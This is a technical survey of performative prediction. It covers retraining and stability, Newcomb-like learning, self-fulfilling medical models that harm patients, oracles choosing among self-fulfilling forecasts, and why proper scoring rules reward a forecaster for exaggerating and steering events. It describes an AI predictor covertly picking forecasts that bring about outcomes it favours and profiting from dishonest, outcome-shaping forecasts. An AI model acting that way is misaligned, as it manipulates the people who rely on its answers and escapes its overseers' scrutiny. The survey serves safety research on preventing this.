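Randomising is enough for one-shot prediction with convex losses, but not when the agent acts over many steps. With a single step, the chance of survival is linear in the policy, so randomising is still enough. Over more steps, the chance of survival is a product of several probabilities, and the convexity that the prediction result relied on is lost.

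The failure depends on policies that make a fresh random choice at each stage. An agent that tossed one coin at the start and kept to the result would survive as often as the two rivals do on average, provided that the rules depended on the coin's odds and not on how it landed. Mixing over complete plans like this soon becomes unmanageable in larger problems, because H two-way choices allow 2^H plans.

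### How much stability a learner can get

Local stability requires no assumption about how the rules respond. Mandal obtains it with Hedge, a no-regret algorithm that runs separately in each state and repeatedly shifts probability towards actions with higher expected total reward. The size of each shift is weighted by how often the deployed policy visits the state. After T deployments, with S states and K actions, the local gap is at most

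[1/(1 − δ)²] × √(S ln K / 2T)

This is slow. With ten states, four actions and δ = 0.9, it takes about 69,000 deployments to guarantee a gap of 1, where the maximum total reward is 10.

For global stability, Mandal assumes a bounded transition range. There must be some fixed set of transition probabilities from which the actual ones never stray far. For every policy, state and action, the absolute differences in the probabilities of the next state must add up to at most τ. Within that range the transitions may jump, and the rewards may change in any way. Hedge without the visit weights then achieves a global gap of at most

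[1/(1 − δ)²] × √(ln K / 2T) + δτ/(1 − δ)³

Only the first term vanishes as T grows. If transitions were fixed, the rival's visits would be the same in every round, and low regret in each state would add up to low regret overall. A range of τ can change the shares of time spent in the different states by up to δτ/(1 − δ) in total, and the second term allows for the worst possible effect of this change.

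Mandal also proves a lower bound of δτ/(8(1 − δ)) for learners that see only the runs they generate. The bound comes from an example in which one of K actions succeeds slightly more often than the others if the policy chooses it less than half the time, and slightly less often otherwise. With too few runs, the learner can't tell which action it is. The theorem covers only learners with at most K/(24τ²) runs, or about 8,300 for K = 20 and τ = 0.01, although Mandal calls the remaining gap unavoidable. A learner that has identified the action can bring the gap close to zero by mixing policies that choose it just under half the time and exactly half the time.

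The survival chain produces a gap that no amount of data can remove. With δ = 0.9 and τ = 0.01, this gap is about 0.005 for a chain of 20 stages, while the lower bound for limited data is 0.011 and the upper bound is 9. Total reward can't exceed 10, so an upper bound of 9 guarantees very little. The maximum size of the lasting gap is still unknown.

A similar gap between local and global stability can arise with two players and fixed rules. If a second player chooses which action is safe at each stage, it can mix equally between its two constant strategies while the first player chooses between the actions with even odds. This combination is exactly locally stable but not globally stable. Other learning agents can therefore cause the problem without any performative change in the rules.

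### Methods that look for the optimal policy

Retraining and Hedge both treat the current rules as given, but to find an optimal policy, a learner must also estimate the steering term. The algorithm in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) deploys pairs of policies on opposite sides of the current one, compares their total rewards, and uses the differences to move toward higher reward. Because each trial policy runs under its own rules, these differences include the effect of the changed rules.

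The algorithm comes within any chosen error of the optimum. The number of trials it needs grows roughly as the inverse fourth power of that error, so an error of 0.1 takes on the order of 10,000 trials, ignoring constants. The proof assumes that the rules change smoothly with the policy and that every policy visits every state sufficiently often. It also requires a bonus for randomness in the agent's choices, strong enough to outweigh the changes in the rules. Under these conditions, any point where the total gradient offers no improvement is optimal, so the algorithm can't get stuck at a merely local optimum. But the policy it finds is optimal for reward plus bonus and may not be the best for reward alone.

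A stronger bonus can't compensate for strong feedback, because the policy's effect on transitions also changes how much of the bonus the agent collects. With ten states, four actions and δ = 0.9, the conditions require the transitions' sensitivity to be below one millionth, even if the agent visits all states equally often. The theorem therefore covers only very weak feedback, though the algorithm may well work outside this range, and it earned more than retraining in a simulation.

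*Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) adds two terms to the usual gradient, one for changes in rewards and one for changes in transitions. In its example, a bank's approval rate gradually shifts the average credit score of its applicants, and taking this into account changes the best lending threshold. The paper's convergence guarantee is loose, allowing a shortfall of slightly more than 1/(1 − δ), which is half the possible range of total reward if rewards lie between −1 and 1.

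### Newcomb's problem and ratifiable policies

Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, is the best-known example of a choice whose consequences depend on what kind of agent is choosing. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) turns it into a learning problem. The agent takes either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent box that always contains 5. Before the agent chooses, a predictor who knows its policy, but not the result of any random draw, either puts 10 in the opaque box or leaves it empty. If the policy takes only the opaque box with probability p, the predictor fills that box with probability p.

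| Agent takes | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque box only | 10 | 0 | 10p |
| Both boxes | 15 | 5 | 10p + 5 |

Under any policy, taking both boxes gives 5 more reward than taking one. But if p is the probability of taking only one box, the policy's expected reward is 5 + 5p, which is highest when the agent never takes both. The gradient with respect to p is −5 with the predictor's behaviour held fixed, and the steering term adds 10, for a total of 5.

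A policy is ratifiable if every action it might take has the highest expected reward, given that the agent follows that policy. With a single state, ratifiability is the same as performative stability. The only ratifiable policy here is always taking both boxes, which earns 5, while always taking one box earns 10. Decision theorists disagree about whether rational choices must be ratifiable.

Many reinforcement learning algorithms are value-based. They estimate the value of each action and mostly choose the one with the highest estimate. Suppose such a learner had settled on one box but still occasionally tried taking both. It would receive about 10 for one box and 15 for both, its estimates would reflect this, and it would switch. As it switched, the predictor would fill the opaque box less often and both rewards would fall, but taking both would always give 5 more. Bell and colleagues proved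 more generally that if a learner's estimates become accurate and it almost always takes the action with the highest estimate in the end, it can converge only to a ratifiable policy. A learner that stops exploring can stay with one box, because it never learns the reward for taking both. Chen and Huang's trial method would also favour one box, since it compares whole policies. For instance, p = 0.6 earns 8 and p = 0.4 earns 7.

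Bell and colleagues see the same structure in traffic. Giving way may be the best response to how others are driving at any moment, but people are more likely to cut in front of a car if they know it always gives way.

A ratifiable policy always exists if rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy, but a learner may never settle on one. In the Death in Damascus problem, the agent chooses between two cities and survives only if Death, who can predict its policy, goes to the other one. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with probability 1/2, and it is also optimal. An ε-greedy learner, which takes the action with the highest estimated value except for rare random trials, can't converge to this policy because it always strongly favours one city or the other.

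Softmax learners can settle on a mix of actions, because they give actions with similar estimated values similar probabilities. In simulations of a version in which meeting Death in Aleppo was less bad, they reliably learned to choose Aleppo with the correct probability of 2/3, as long as they reduced their randomness slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also constructed a problem with three actions in which softmax learners almost surely never converge. The only ratifiable policy there is to choose each action with equal probability, but near that policy, choosing an action more often increases its expected reward, so learning pushes the policy away from equal probabilities. In simulations of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that copied the learner's probabilities, with losses weighted ten times as heavily as wins, ε-greedy learners kept switching between moves in longer and longer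 cycles.

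## Is a self-consistent solution a good one, and who picks among several?

A stable model fits the data it brings about, but another model might have brought about data with a much lower loss. Perdomo and colleagues proved a limit on how far apart stable and optimal models can be. If the loss is γ-strongly convex and the distribution map has sensitivity ε, then any stable model and any optimal model satisfy

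‖θ_stable − θ_optimal‖ ≤ 2Lε/γ

where L is the most that the loss can change per unit of movement in a data point.

The bound follows from comparing the two models, a distance d apart, on the stable model's data. The stable model is the best fit there, so by strong convexity the optimal model's loss is higher by at least γd²/2. The optimal model's loss on its own data is no higher than the stable model's loss on the stable model's data. Switching the optimal model from its own data to the stable model's data therefore raises its loss by at least γd²/2. But the data move by at most εd on average, which can raise the loss by at most Lεd. So γd²/2 ≤ Lεd, and dividing by γd/2 gives d ≤ 2Lε/γ. The same argument shows that the stable model's performative risk is at most 2(Lε)²/γ above the minimum.

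For the biased coin with μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25, the bound is informative. Changing the outcome from 0 to 1 changes the squared error by at most 1, so L = 1, and γ = 2. The two models can then be at most 0.25 apart, and are actually 0.133 apart. Their risks can differ by at most 0.063, and differ by 0.009.

### When retraining finds the worst model

A stable model can be a poor choice even when feedback is weak enough for retraining to converge. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which the only stable model has the highest performative risk of any model.

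In a one-parameter economic version, a firm makes θ units of a product, where θ is between 0 and a maximum R, at a total cost of θ²/2. People value the product more when others have it, as with fax machines, so the firm can charge a price of z = 0.75θ. The loss is cost minus revenue, θ²/2 − θz.

At each retraining, the firm takes the current price z as given and chooses the most profitable output, which is θ = z. A firm that starts with an output of 1 can charge 0.75, so it cuts output to 0.75. The price then falls to 0.5625, and the firm cuts output again. Each cut is the best response to the current price, but profit falls from 0.25 to 0.141 to 0.079 and approaches zero along with output, which is stable only at zero. Once the price has adjusted, profit is θ²/4, so zero is the worst possible output and the best is the largest allowed, R. If R = 10, the firm gives up a profit of 25 by settling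 at zero.

In this example γ and β are both 1, so ρ = εβ/γ is 0.75 and retraining is certain to converge. The ordinary term of the gradient is 0.25θ, which pushes output down. The steering term is −0.75θ, which pushes output up and is three times as large, but retraining leaves it out.

The distance bound still holds here, but it is uninformative because no two permitted outputs are more than R apart and the bound is 1.5R. It is this large because a one-unit change in the price changes the loss by θ, so L equals R. Looking only at ε and γ can make the bound seem tighter than it is, since L can grow with the range of permitted models. Making ε small does not solve the problem. If the loss is θ²/2 − 75θz and the data respond with z = 0.01θ, the sensitivity is only 0.01, but the performative risk is the same as before.

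For a general version of the example, with loss γθ²/2 − βθz and response z = εθ, the performative risk is (γ/2 − εβ)θ². Zero is the best model if ρ is below 1/2 and the worst if it is above. When ρ is between 1/2 and 1, retraining therefore reliably leads to the worst model.

Miller and colleagues proved that 1/2 is also a more general threshold, with the performative risk convex if ρ is at most 1/2 and the distribution map satisfies a condition called mixture dominance. Under this condition, when a model partway between two others is deployed, any fixed model's average loss on the resulting data is no higher than on the corresponding mixture of the data from those two. For some kinds of response, the risk is convex however strong the feedback. For example, suppose a forecast of an election margin is linear in θ and shifts the actual margin by an amount that is also linear in θ. The forecast's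 error is then linear in θ, and the square of a linear function is convex.

When the risk is convex, a deployer searching for the optimum can move towards it through small trial changes. Convexity does not change where retraining ends up, though. In the coin example, ρ is 0.25 and the risk is convex, but retraining still stops short of the optimal model.

### Accurate forecasts that harm patients

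A model can be optimal for its loss function and still be a bad one if the loss function measures the wrong thing. In medicine, the usual measures of a prediction model's performance leave out what matters most, which is how patients fare once doctors act on the predictions. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. It decides to treat only those likely to live longest, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so a hospital following the model would not treat them, even though their tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

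Suppose, for example, that patients are split evenly between the two tumour types. The hospital used to treat everyone, but now treats only patients with a predicted survival chance above 60%.

| Tumour | Survival if treated | Survival if untreated | Model's forecast | Treated under the new policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 70% | 70% | 70% | Yes |
| Fast-growing | 50% | 30% | 50% | No |

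Overall survival falls from 60% to 50%, yet the model appears to improve. Researchers often judge such models by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher predicted chance of survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC does not fall after deployment, and harmful if some group of patients fares worse than before. Their theorem covers a binary treatment, outcome and patient feature. It assumes that the old policy treated everyone or no one, that the new policy treats only one of the two groups, and that the mix of patients stays the same. Under these assumptions, the model is self-fulfilling if the treatment does not make the predicted outcome less likely in either group.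 It is harmful if the new policy withholds the treatment from a group the treatment helps, or gives it to a group it hurts. These conditions don't depend on the model's accuracy on past records, so a model that does well in a validation study can still be harmful.

A falling AUC can be a good sign for the same reason. Suppose a model identifies patients with a 40% risk of a heart attack, compared with 10% for everyone else, and doctors give the high-risk patients a drug that halves their risk. If the groups are equally large, the AUC drops from 0.70 to 0.60. A hospital that monitored only the AUC might withdraw the model even though using it was preventing heart attacks.

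A check of calibration, by contrast, would reveal the change in the cancer example, because the model predicted 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 30% of them now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that if a model is calibrated both on past records and after deployment, it has changed treatment only where treatment makes no difference, which makes it useless for deciding whom to treat.

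Retraining removes even this warning sign. The retrained model predicts 70% and 30%, the hospital treats the same patients as before, and the predictions come true. This is the only stable model in the example, and it is also optimal if the loss is squared error. To get patients with fast-growing tumours treated, a model would have to forecast a survival chance above 60%, when only 50% of them would survive even with treatment. The expected squared error of that forecast would be at least 0.26, compared with 0.21 for an accurate forecast of 30%. Choosing a model for either stability or optimality therefore means withholding a treatment that would save one in five of these patients.

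The evidence that this happens without extreme treatment effects comes from simulations, in which van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful self-fulfilling models, including some whose AUC rose by more than 0.1. They recommend randomised trials that give only some caregivers access to the model and compare how the two groups' patients fare. They also recommend models that predict the outcome under each treatment, which would have shown that radiotherapy helped the patients with fast-growing tumours.

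A harmful prophecy can also persist after the facts that supported it have changed. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* considers a rule that denies ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to patients with a predicted survival chance below 10%. If the technology improved enough to save some of these patients, nobody would notice, because none of them would receive it. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* adds that a prediction can distort learning even when it doesn't change the outcome. If doctors withdraw treatment from a patient who would have died anyway, the prediction changes only how the patient dies, but the record can't show whether the prediction was right.

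### People whose expectations are the reference point

The distinction between stable and optimal solutions also appears in economics. *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2006) assumes that people care both about what they get and about how it compares with what they recently expected. An employee who expected a salary of $60,000 experiences $50,000 as a loss. What people expect depends partly on what they plan to do, so a plan changes the standard by which they judge its result.

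Let U(F | G) be a person's expected utility when the actual outcomes follow the distribution F and she had expected the distribution G. Kőszegi and Rabin define a personal equilibrium as a plan that she would want to carry out if she had expected to:

U(F | F) ≥ U(F′ | F) for every available F′

There may be several such plans. The preferred personal equilibrium is the one with the highest U(F | F). Kőszegi and Rabin's later paper, *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, added the choice-acclimating personal equilibrium, which is the plan with the highest U(F | F) among all available plans, whether or not she would stick to it without a commitment.

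In their example, a person has a 50% chance of having to pay $100 and can insure against it for $55. Suppose that each dollar she pays subtracts one unit of utility, each dollar gained relative to her expectations adds one, and each dollar lost relative to them subtracts two more. If she expected to insure but takes the risk instead, she pays $50 on average and is equally likely to end up $55 better off than expected or $45 worse off. Her utility is −50 + 27.5 − 45 = −67.5. The table gives the other cases and those for a price of $70.

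| Price | What she does | Utility if she expected to insure | Utility if she expected to take the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $55 | Insures | −55 | −87.5 |
| $55 | Takes the risk | −67.5 | −75 |
| $70 | Insures | −70 | −125 |
| $70 | Takes the risk | −45 | −75 |

At $55, both plans are personal equilibria, because each is the better choice if she expected to follow it. Insuring is the preferred personal equilibrium, because −55 is higher than −75. At $70, only taking the risk is a personal equilibrium. If she expected to insure, she would change her mind at the last minute and save the money. But committing to insurance in advance would give her −70 instead of −75, so insuring is the choice-acclimating equilibrium.

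These equilibria formally match the solutions in performative prediction exactly if the decoupled risk DPR(G, F) is defined as −U(F | G). A personal equilibrium is then a stable solution, the preferred one is the stable solution with the lowest risk, and the choice-acclimating one is an optimal solution. But in Kőszegi and Rabin's theory, the best stable solution and the optimal one differ only under uncertainty. When outcomes are certain, a person who gets what she expected feels no gain or loss, and Kőszegi and Rabin show that the preferred equilibrium is then the option she would choose if expectations didn't matter. In performative prediction, the two solutions can differ even when outcomes are certain. Nothing is uncertain in the example of the firm, yet its only stable output is the worst one.

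Their account of when each concept applies also carries over. Personal equilibrium describes decisions made shortly before the outcome, when expectations are already in place, and the choice-acclimating concept describes commitments made long before it. A bank that refits its lending model every month is like someone who decides about insurance at the last minute, while a bank that can commit to a lending rule for years is like someone who signs the insurance contract early.

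The match is weaker for choosing among several equilibria. Kőszegi and Rabin assume that people can make any plan they know they will follow through, and so choose the best of these plans. Retraining involves no such choice. In the bank-run example, the newspaper's first forecast determines whether its forecasts end up at 10% or 90%, regardless of which is better for depositors.

The measure of what is best also differs. U(F | F) represents the person's own welfare, so it makes sense for her to prefer the equilibrium where it is highest. A forecaster's squared error doesn't represent anyone's welfare, and by that measure forecasts of 10% and 90% are equally good, even though the 90% forecast makes a bank run nine times as likely.

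Having several equilibria is not rare. In a simpler case from Columbia University lecture slides, a buyer values a pair of earmuffs at 1. If losses weigh twice as much as gains, then at any price between 0.5 and 2 she will buy them if she expected to and won't if she didn't.

### Who chooses among forecasts that would come true?

An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks one how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will also read the answer. If the oracle announces 0.1, little money or effort goes into the startup and its chance of success really is 0.1, whereas announcing 0.9 makes the chance 0.9. An announcement of 0.8 would also come true, but it is unstable, because a slightly different number would start a drift towards 0.1 or 0.9.

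Accuracy alone doesn't determine which number to report. The rule used to choose the number also determines the startup's prospects, based on considerations the founder never raised. If that rule emerges from training and nobody has examined it, a capable system could use it to bring about outcomes it favours without ever giving a false answer.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes taking this choice away from the predictor. Its design, called Scientist AI, trains the predictor on a fixed dataset, with no training signal that depends on the effects of its answers. The predictor treats releasing a forecast as an intervention, so for each number q it can estimate how likely the event would be if the system released q. That question has a single answer for each q, even when several values of q would be accurate if released.

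A separate program, the scaffold, decides what to release. Its criteria must be explicit and open to audit. For example, Bengio and colleagues allow it to prefer the forecast with the lowest predicted probability of a specified harm. In the bank-run example, it would announce 10% instead of 90% if the designers had listed a bank run as a harm. If no forecast would come true exactly, the scaffold can release one that comes close.

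This makes the choice visible, but somebody still has to make it. Most people would agree about the bank run. The startup is harder, since 0.9 helps the founder but also draws investors' money into a company that may fail. Bengio and colleagues leave the definition of harm to the designers and call it a very difficult normative question. They also list several acceptable criteria without ranking them. Comparing how close the forecasts are to accurate may not narrow the options at all. If the public's reaction jumps at 50% so that every forecast is wrong by one percentage point, whoever chooses needs another criterion.

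Choosing well among accurate forecasts also doesn't help when the only accurate one is harmful, as the 30% forecast is for patients with fast-growing tumours. For such cases, the design also has a guardrail that withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by at least a threshold α. With no forecast, the hospital would treat these patients and 50% would die, so the log-odds of death would be 0. With the forecast, 70% would die, and the log-odds would be ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The guardrail would therefore withhold the forecast for any α up to about 0.85, if the predictor correctly estimated what the hospital would do and how much the treatment helps.

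### Answering with a set

Heitzig would remove the choice by having the oracle report a set of probabilities that a mathematical rule determines in advance. People consult an oracle to act on its answer, so he does not try to stop the answer from influencing events, and he rejects asking what would happen if nobody read it.

Let C be a set of probabilities that the oracle might report, and let f(C) be the probability of the event if the oracle reports C. The no-information baseline is f(∅), the probability of the event if the oracle declines to answer.

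Requiring only that f(C) lie in C, so that the reported set contains the true probability, is too weak. In the startup example, {0.1} and {0.9} both meet this requirement but have no element in common, so there is no smallest set that meets it and the oracle would still have to choose. The set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 also meets it, but the founder would learn nothing from it.

Heitzig's stronger requirement also covers people who act on only part of the answer. Someone who hears "between 0.3 and 0.4" may decide to plan for 0.4. For any set C, let F(C) contain the probabilities that would result from each possible part of C:

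F(C) = {f(C′) : C′ is a subset of C}

A set C is strongly self-consistent if F(C) = C. This means that whichever part of the answer people act on, the resulting probability is in C, and every probability in C results from people acting on some part of the answer.

The operator F is monotone, meaning that enlarging C never removes anything from F(C), because a larger set has every subset of the smaller one. This is true however people react. By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, F therefore has a least fixed point, which is a self-consistent set contained in every other self-consistent set.

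To prove this, let M be the intersection of all sets C for which F(C) lies inside C. At least one such C exists, the set of all probabilities. Since M lies inside each C, by monotonicity F(M) lies inside each F(C), and therefore inside each C. So F(M) lies inside M. By monotonicity again, F(F(M)) lies inside F(M), so F(M) is also one of the sets C. M therefore lies inside F(M), and the two are equal. Every self-consistent set is also one of the sets C, so M is the smallest self-consistent set. Unlike Brouwer's theorem, this argument doesn't require continuity, and it singles out one solution.

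The least fixed point always contains the baseline, because the empty set is a subset of every set. If the answer doesn't affect the event, the least fixed point contains only the baseline, so the oracle effectively gives an ordinary forecast.

Sets of scattered points are awkward to report, so Heitzig also develops a version in which answers must be intervals. The operator then returns the smallest interval that contains the baseline and the reactions to all intervals within C. Suppose that announcing a single number p leads to a probability of 0.2 + 0.5p, and that the baseline is 0.3. Suppose also that people never react to an interval more strongly than they would to some number in it, so that the result lies between the lowest and highest reactions to single numbers in the interval. Starting from the empty set, the steps are:

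1. Declining to answer gives 0.3, so the interval is just 0.3.
2. Announcing 0.3 gives 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.35, so the interval grows to 0.3–0.35.
3. Announcing 0.35 gives 0.375, so it grows to 0.3–0.375.
4. Announcing 0.375 gives 0.3875, so it grows to 0.3–0.3875.

The upper end approaches 0.4, where the process stops because 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4, so the oracle reports 0.3–0.4. Suppose the reaction to single numbers is continuous and never decreases as the number rises. Heitzig proved that the range then always runs from the baseline to the forecast reached by starting there and repeatedly replacing the forecast with its result.

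In this case the rule makes the forecast less precise without removing any choice, since 0.4 is the only single forecast that would come true. Acting on any number in the interval would produce a probability between 0.35 and 0.4. The interval includes its lower half only because it has to include the baseline.

When several forecasts would come true, the interval can omit some of them. In the bank-run example, under the same assumption about how people react to intervals, a baseline of 30% gives an answer of 10–30%, which leaves out 60% and 90%. Heitzig considers this correct, because someone who started from the baseline would never arrive at the others. But the answer depends heavily on the baseline. A baseline of 59% gives 10–59%, and one of 61% gives 61–90%. A small error or deliberate bias in estimating what would happen without an answer could therefore switch the report from one range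 to the other.

Heitzig also offers an even-handed version, the smallest self-consistent set that contains the baseline and every single-value forecast that would come true. In his version of the startup example, the baseline is 0.4 and uncertainty pulls the result back towards it. The least fixed point contains the values from 0.10 to about 0.26 and some scattered points up to 0.4, while the even-handed set is the whole range from 0.1 to 0.9. A founder who heard that range would learn very little, and her chance of success would be about 0.41. The designers have to choose which version to use, after which the oracle has no choice left to make.

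A neutral rule can still produce a harmful answer. For the patients with fast-growing tumours, the baseline is 50%, and the interval answer is 30–50%. A doctor who compared this interval with the 60% cutoff would withhold treatment, and only 30% would survive. Heitzig suggests that a guardrail could use sets more cautiously, by judging an answer by the highest probability of harm in the set rather than by a single estimate.

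It is also hard to train an oracle to report sets of probabilities. A proper scoring rule can reward an honest forecast of a single probability, at least when the forecast doesn't affect the outcome, but Heitzig notes that such rules are hard to construct for sets. Whether or not an event happens, the outcome doesn't directly show whether 30–40% was the right range. He therefore proposes to train a network to predict a single probability for each possible report, score it against what happens, and use a separate search procedure to calculate the set. The network is never rewarded for the set that the search selects. But the search depends on predictions for many possible reports, and the oracle makes only one of them, so most of those predictions are never tested. Heitzig leaves open how to estimate the reactions to the other reports.

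## Does rewarding accuracy keep a forecaster honest?

Forecasts of a single probability are easy to score when the forecast doesn't affect the event, though even then some scoring rules reward exaggeration. Suppose a weather forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70%, and her score is the probability she gave to the actual outcome. An honest forecast scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average. A forecast of 100% scores 0.7 on average, so she does better by claiming to be certain.

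A proper scoring rule removes this temptation. Let S(p, q) be the average score of the forecast p when the true distribution is q. As Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define it, a score is proper if an honest forecast always earns the highest average:

S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for all p and q

The score is strictly proper if every other forecast earns less. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. The quadratic score is

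2p_i − (p_1² + … + p_n²)

where p_i is the probability given to the outcome that happened. Both are strictly proper. For a yes-or-no event, the quadratic score equals 1 minus twice the squared error, so the two measures rank forecasts in the same way. Under the quadratic score, the weather forecaster earns 0.58 on average for an honest 70% and only 0.4 for claiming certainty.

Developers now use proper scores as training rewards for language models. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about news events and tested it on 965 others (*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, 2026). Training on squared error reduced the model's average squared error from 0.186 to 0.165. The events had all been decided before training began, so the model's forecasts could not affect them. Proper scores guarantee honesty only when forecasts cannot affect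 the outcomes. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) points out that John McCarthy stated this assumption in his 1956 paper on scoring. Most later work made the assumption without stating it.

### Why predictable events pay more

Let G(q) = S(q, q) be the average score of an honest forecast when the true distribution is q. For a yes-or-no event, q is the probability of yes. The average score of a fixed forecast p is q times one number plus 1 − q times another, so it is a straight line in q. Under a proper score, the honest forecast has the highest average score at every q, so G is the upper edge of all these lines and is therefore convex. If the score is strictly proper, G is strictly convex, with no straight stretches.

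The converse also holds. Any convex G yields a proper score, in which the forecast p earns the height at q of the line that touches G at p:

S(p, q) = G(p) + G′(p)(q − p)

According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), McCarthy found the general form of proper scoring rules for a finite number of outcomes, and later authors extended it to continuous quantities.

An honest forecaster's expected score, G, is strictly convex, so a distribution halfway between two others always gives a lower expected score than the average of theirs. The quadratic score has G(q) = 1 − 2q(1 − q), which is 0.5 for an even chance, 0.82 for a probability of 10% or 90%, and 1 for a certainty. The corresponding values for the logarithmic score are −0.69, −0.33 and 0. Both scores treat the two outcomes alike, so an honest forecaster's expected score is always higher when the event is more predictable. An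 asymmetric score may instead give a higher expected score whenever one particular outcome becomes more likely. No strictly proper score has a constant G, so every such score gives a forecaster who can influence the event something to gain by changing its odds.

Boeken and colleagues separate this effect from accuracy by writing the average score as

S(p, q) = G(q) − D(p, q)

where D, the divergence, is zero for an honest forecast and positive for any other if the score is strictly proper. When q is fixed, the forecaster can affect only D, and does best by being honest. When q = f(p), the forecast affects both terms, which is why exaggeration paid in the coin example.

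### The best forecast of a bank run

For the newspaper's forecast of a bank run, the quadratic score gives these averages:

| Forecast | True probability | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.838 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

As with squared error, 100% is the best forecast. By forecasting 100% instead of an honest 90%, the forecaster gains 0.078 because the outcome is more predictable and loses 0.006 because the forecast is inaccurate. Even a forecast of 0%, which is off by eight percentage points, earns more than any honest forecast.

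Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster would not gain by falsely declaring a run certain, because the score would be minus infinity in the 5.4% of cases where no run occurred. The best forecast is about 97%, which makes the true probability about 94%. The exaggeration is smaller, but the bank is still very likely to fail.

No strictly proper score makes a forecast of 60% the best of the honest forecasts. The expected score of an honest forecast is a strictly convex function of the forecast, so it can't be highest at 60%, which lies between the honest forecasts of 10% and 90%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that any fixed point which is a weighted average of other fixed points scores lower than at least one of them.

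### How often honesty is suboptimal

A dishonest forecast can score higher than an honest one even when there is only one fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper score, and every probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is a response f that has that probability as its only fixed point but gives some other forecast a higher score. This can happen even when changing the forecast always changes the outcome's probability by a smaller amount.

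The proof starts from an extreme case in which the event's probability always equals the forecast. Every forecast is then honest, and since G is strictly convex, some forecast earns a higher score than the given probability. Adding a slight pull towards the given probability makes it the only fixed point. If the pull is weak enough, the scores change so little that the other forecast still earns more.

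For example, suppose that a forecast of p makes the event's true probability f(p) = 0.9p + 0.06. Only a forecast of 60% matches the probability it produces, and it has an expected quadratic score of 0.52. A forecast of 100% makes the true probability 96% and has an expected score of 0.92. It is off by only four percentage points, but it is 40 points away from the only fixed point, 60%.

Such cases are the rule. When the forecast is a single probability, the slope of the average score is

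G″(p)(f(p) − p) + f′(p)G′(p)

The first part is the ordinary term and the second is the steering term, with signs reversed because the forecaster maximises a score. At a fixed point the ordinary term is zero, so the fixed point can be optimal only if the steering term is also zero or the forecast is exactly 0 or 1. The steering term is zero only if a small change in the forecast has no effect on the event there, or if the fixed point happens to lie at the minimum of G, which is at 50% for the quadratic and logarithmic scores. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the probability of such a coincidence is zero.

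### How large the error can be

Setting the slope to zero also shows how far an optimal forecast is from the truth:

p − f(p) = f′(p)G′(p)/G″(p)

From this Oesterheld and colleagues derive an upper bound on the error, which also covers optimal forecasts of exactly 0 or 1:

|p − f(p)| ≤ L_f L_G/γ

Here L_f is the sensitivity, the most that the true probability changes per unit of change in the forecast. L_G is the steepest slope of G, which measures how much the forecaster can gain by changing the odds. γ is the smallest curvature of G, which measures how heavily the score penalises inaccuracy. For the quadratic score, L_G is 2 and γ is 4, so the error is at most L_f/2. For the logarithmic score, the slope of G is unbounded, but the curvature grows even faster near 0 and 1. Using the ratio of slope to curvature at each point gives a bound of about 0.22 L_f.

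If L_f is below 1, there is only one fixed point, and the optimal forecast's distance from it is at most 1/(1 − L_f) times the forecast's distance from the truth. This factor has to grow without limit as L_f approaches 1, because the optimal forecast can then be almost 100 percentage points from the fixed point, as Oesterheld and colleagues show.

Simulations to estimate the typical size of errors used straight-line responses with slopes between 0 and 1. Under both scores, the largest error over all fixed points matched the bound for slopes up to 0.5. At a slope of 0.25, the largest error under the quadratic score occurs when the fixed point is 83.3%. The forecaster announces 100%, the true probability is 87.5%, and the error is 12.5 points. Under the logarithmic score, the largest error at that slope is less than six points.

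The error shrinks for steeper slopes because almost anything the forecaster announces nearly comes true. This accuracy is misleading, since the forecaster has the most power over the event at these slopes.

A second simulation used the quadratic score with five possible outcomes. The true distribution depended linearly on the forecast probabilities, with randomly drawn weights. Of 1,000 such responses, 948 produced a result within the two-minute time limit. The average distance between the optimal forecast and the truth was 0.10, equivalent to moving about seven percentage points of probability from one outcome to another. Half of the errors were below 0.076 and a quarter were above 0.138. The bound based on L_f was loose, exceeding the actual error by 0.40 on average. Errors also tended to be larger when the fixed point was far from an even spread, and this mattered slightly more than the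 strength of the response.

These numbers are based on invented responses, and nobody knows whether readers of real forecasts react similarly. But the numbers show that dishonesty doesn't require an unusual response or a very influential forecaster.

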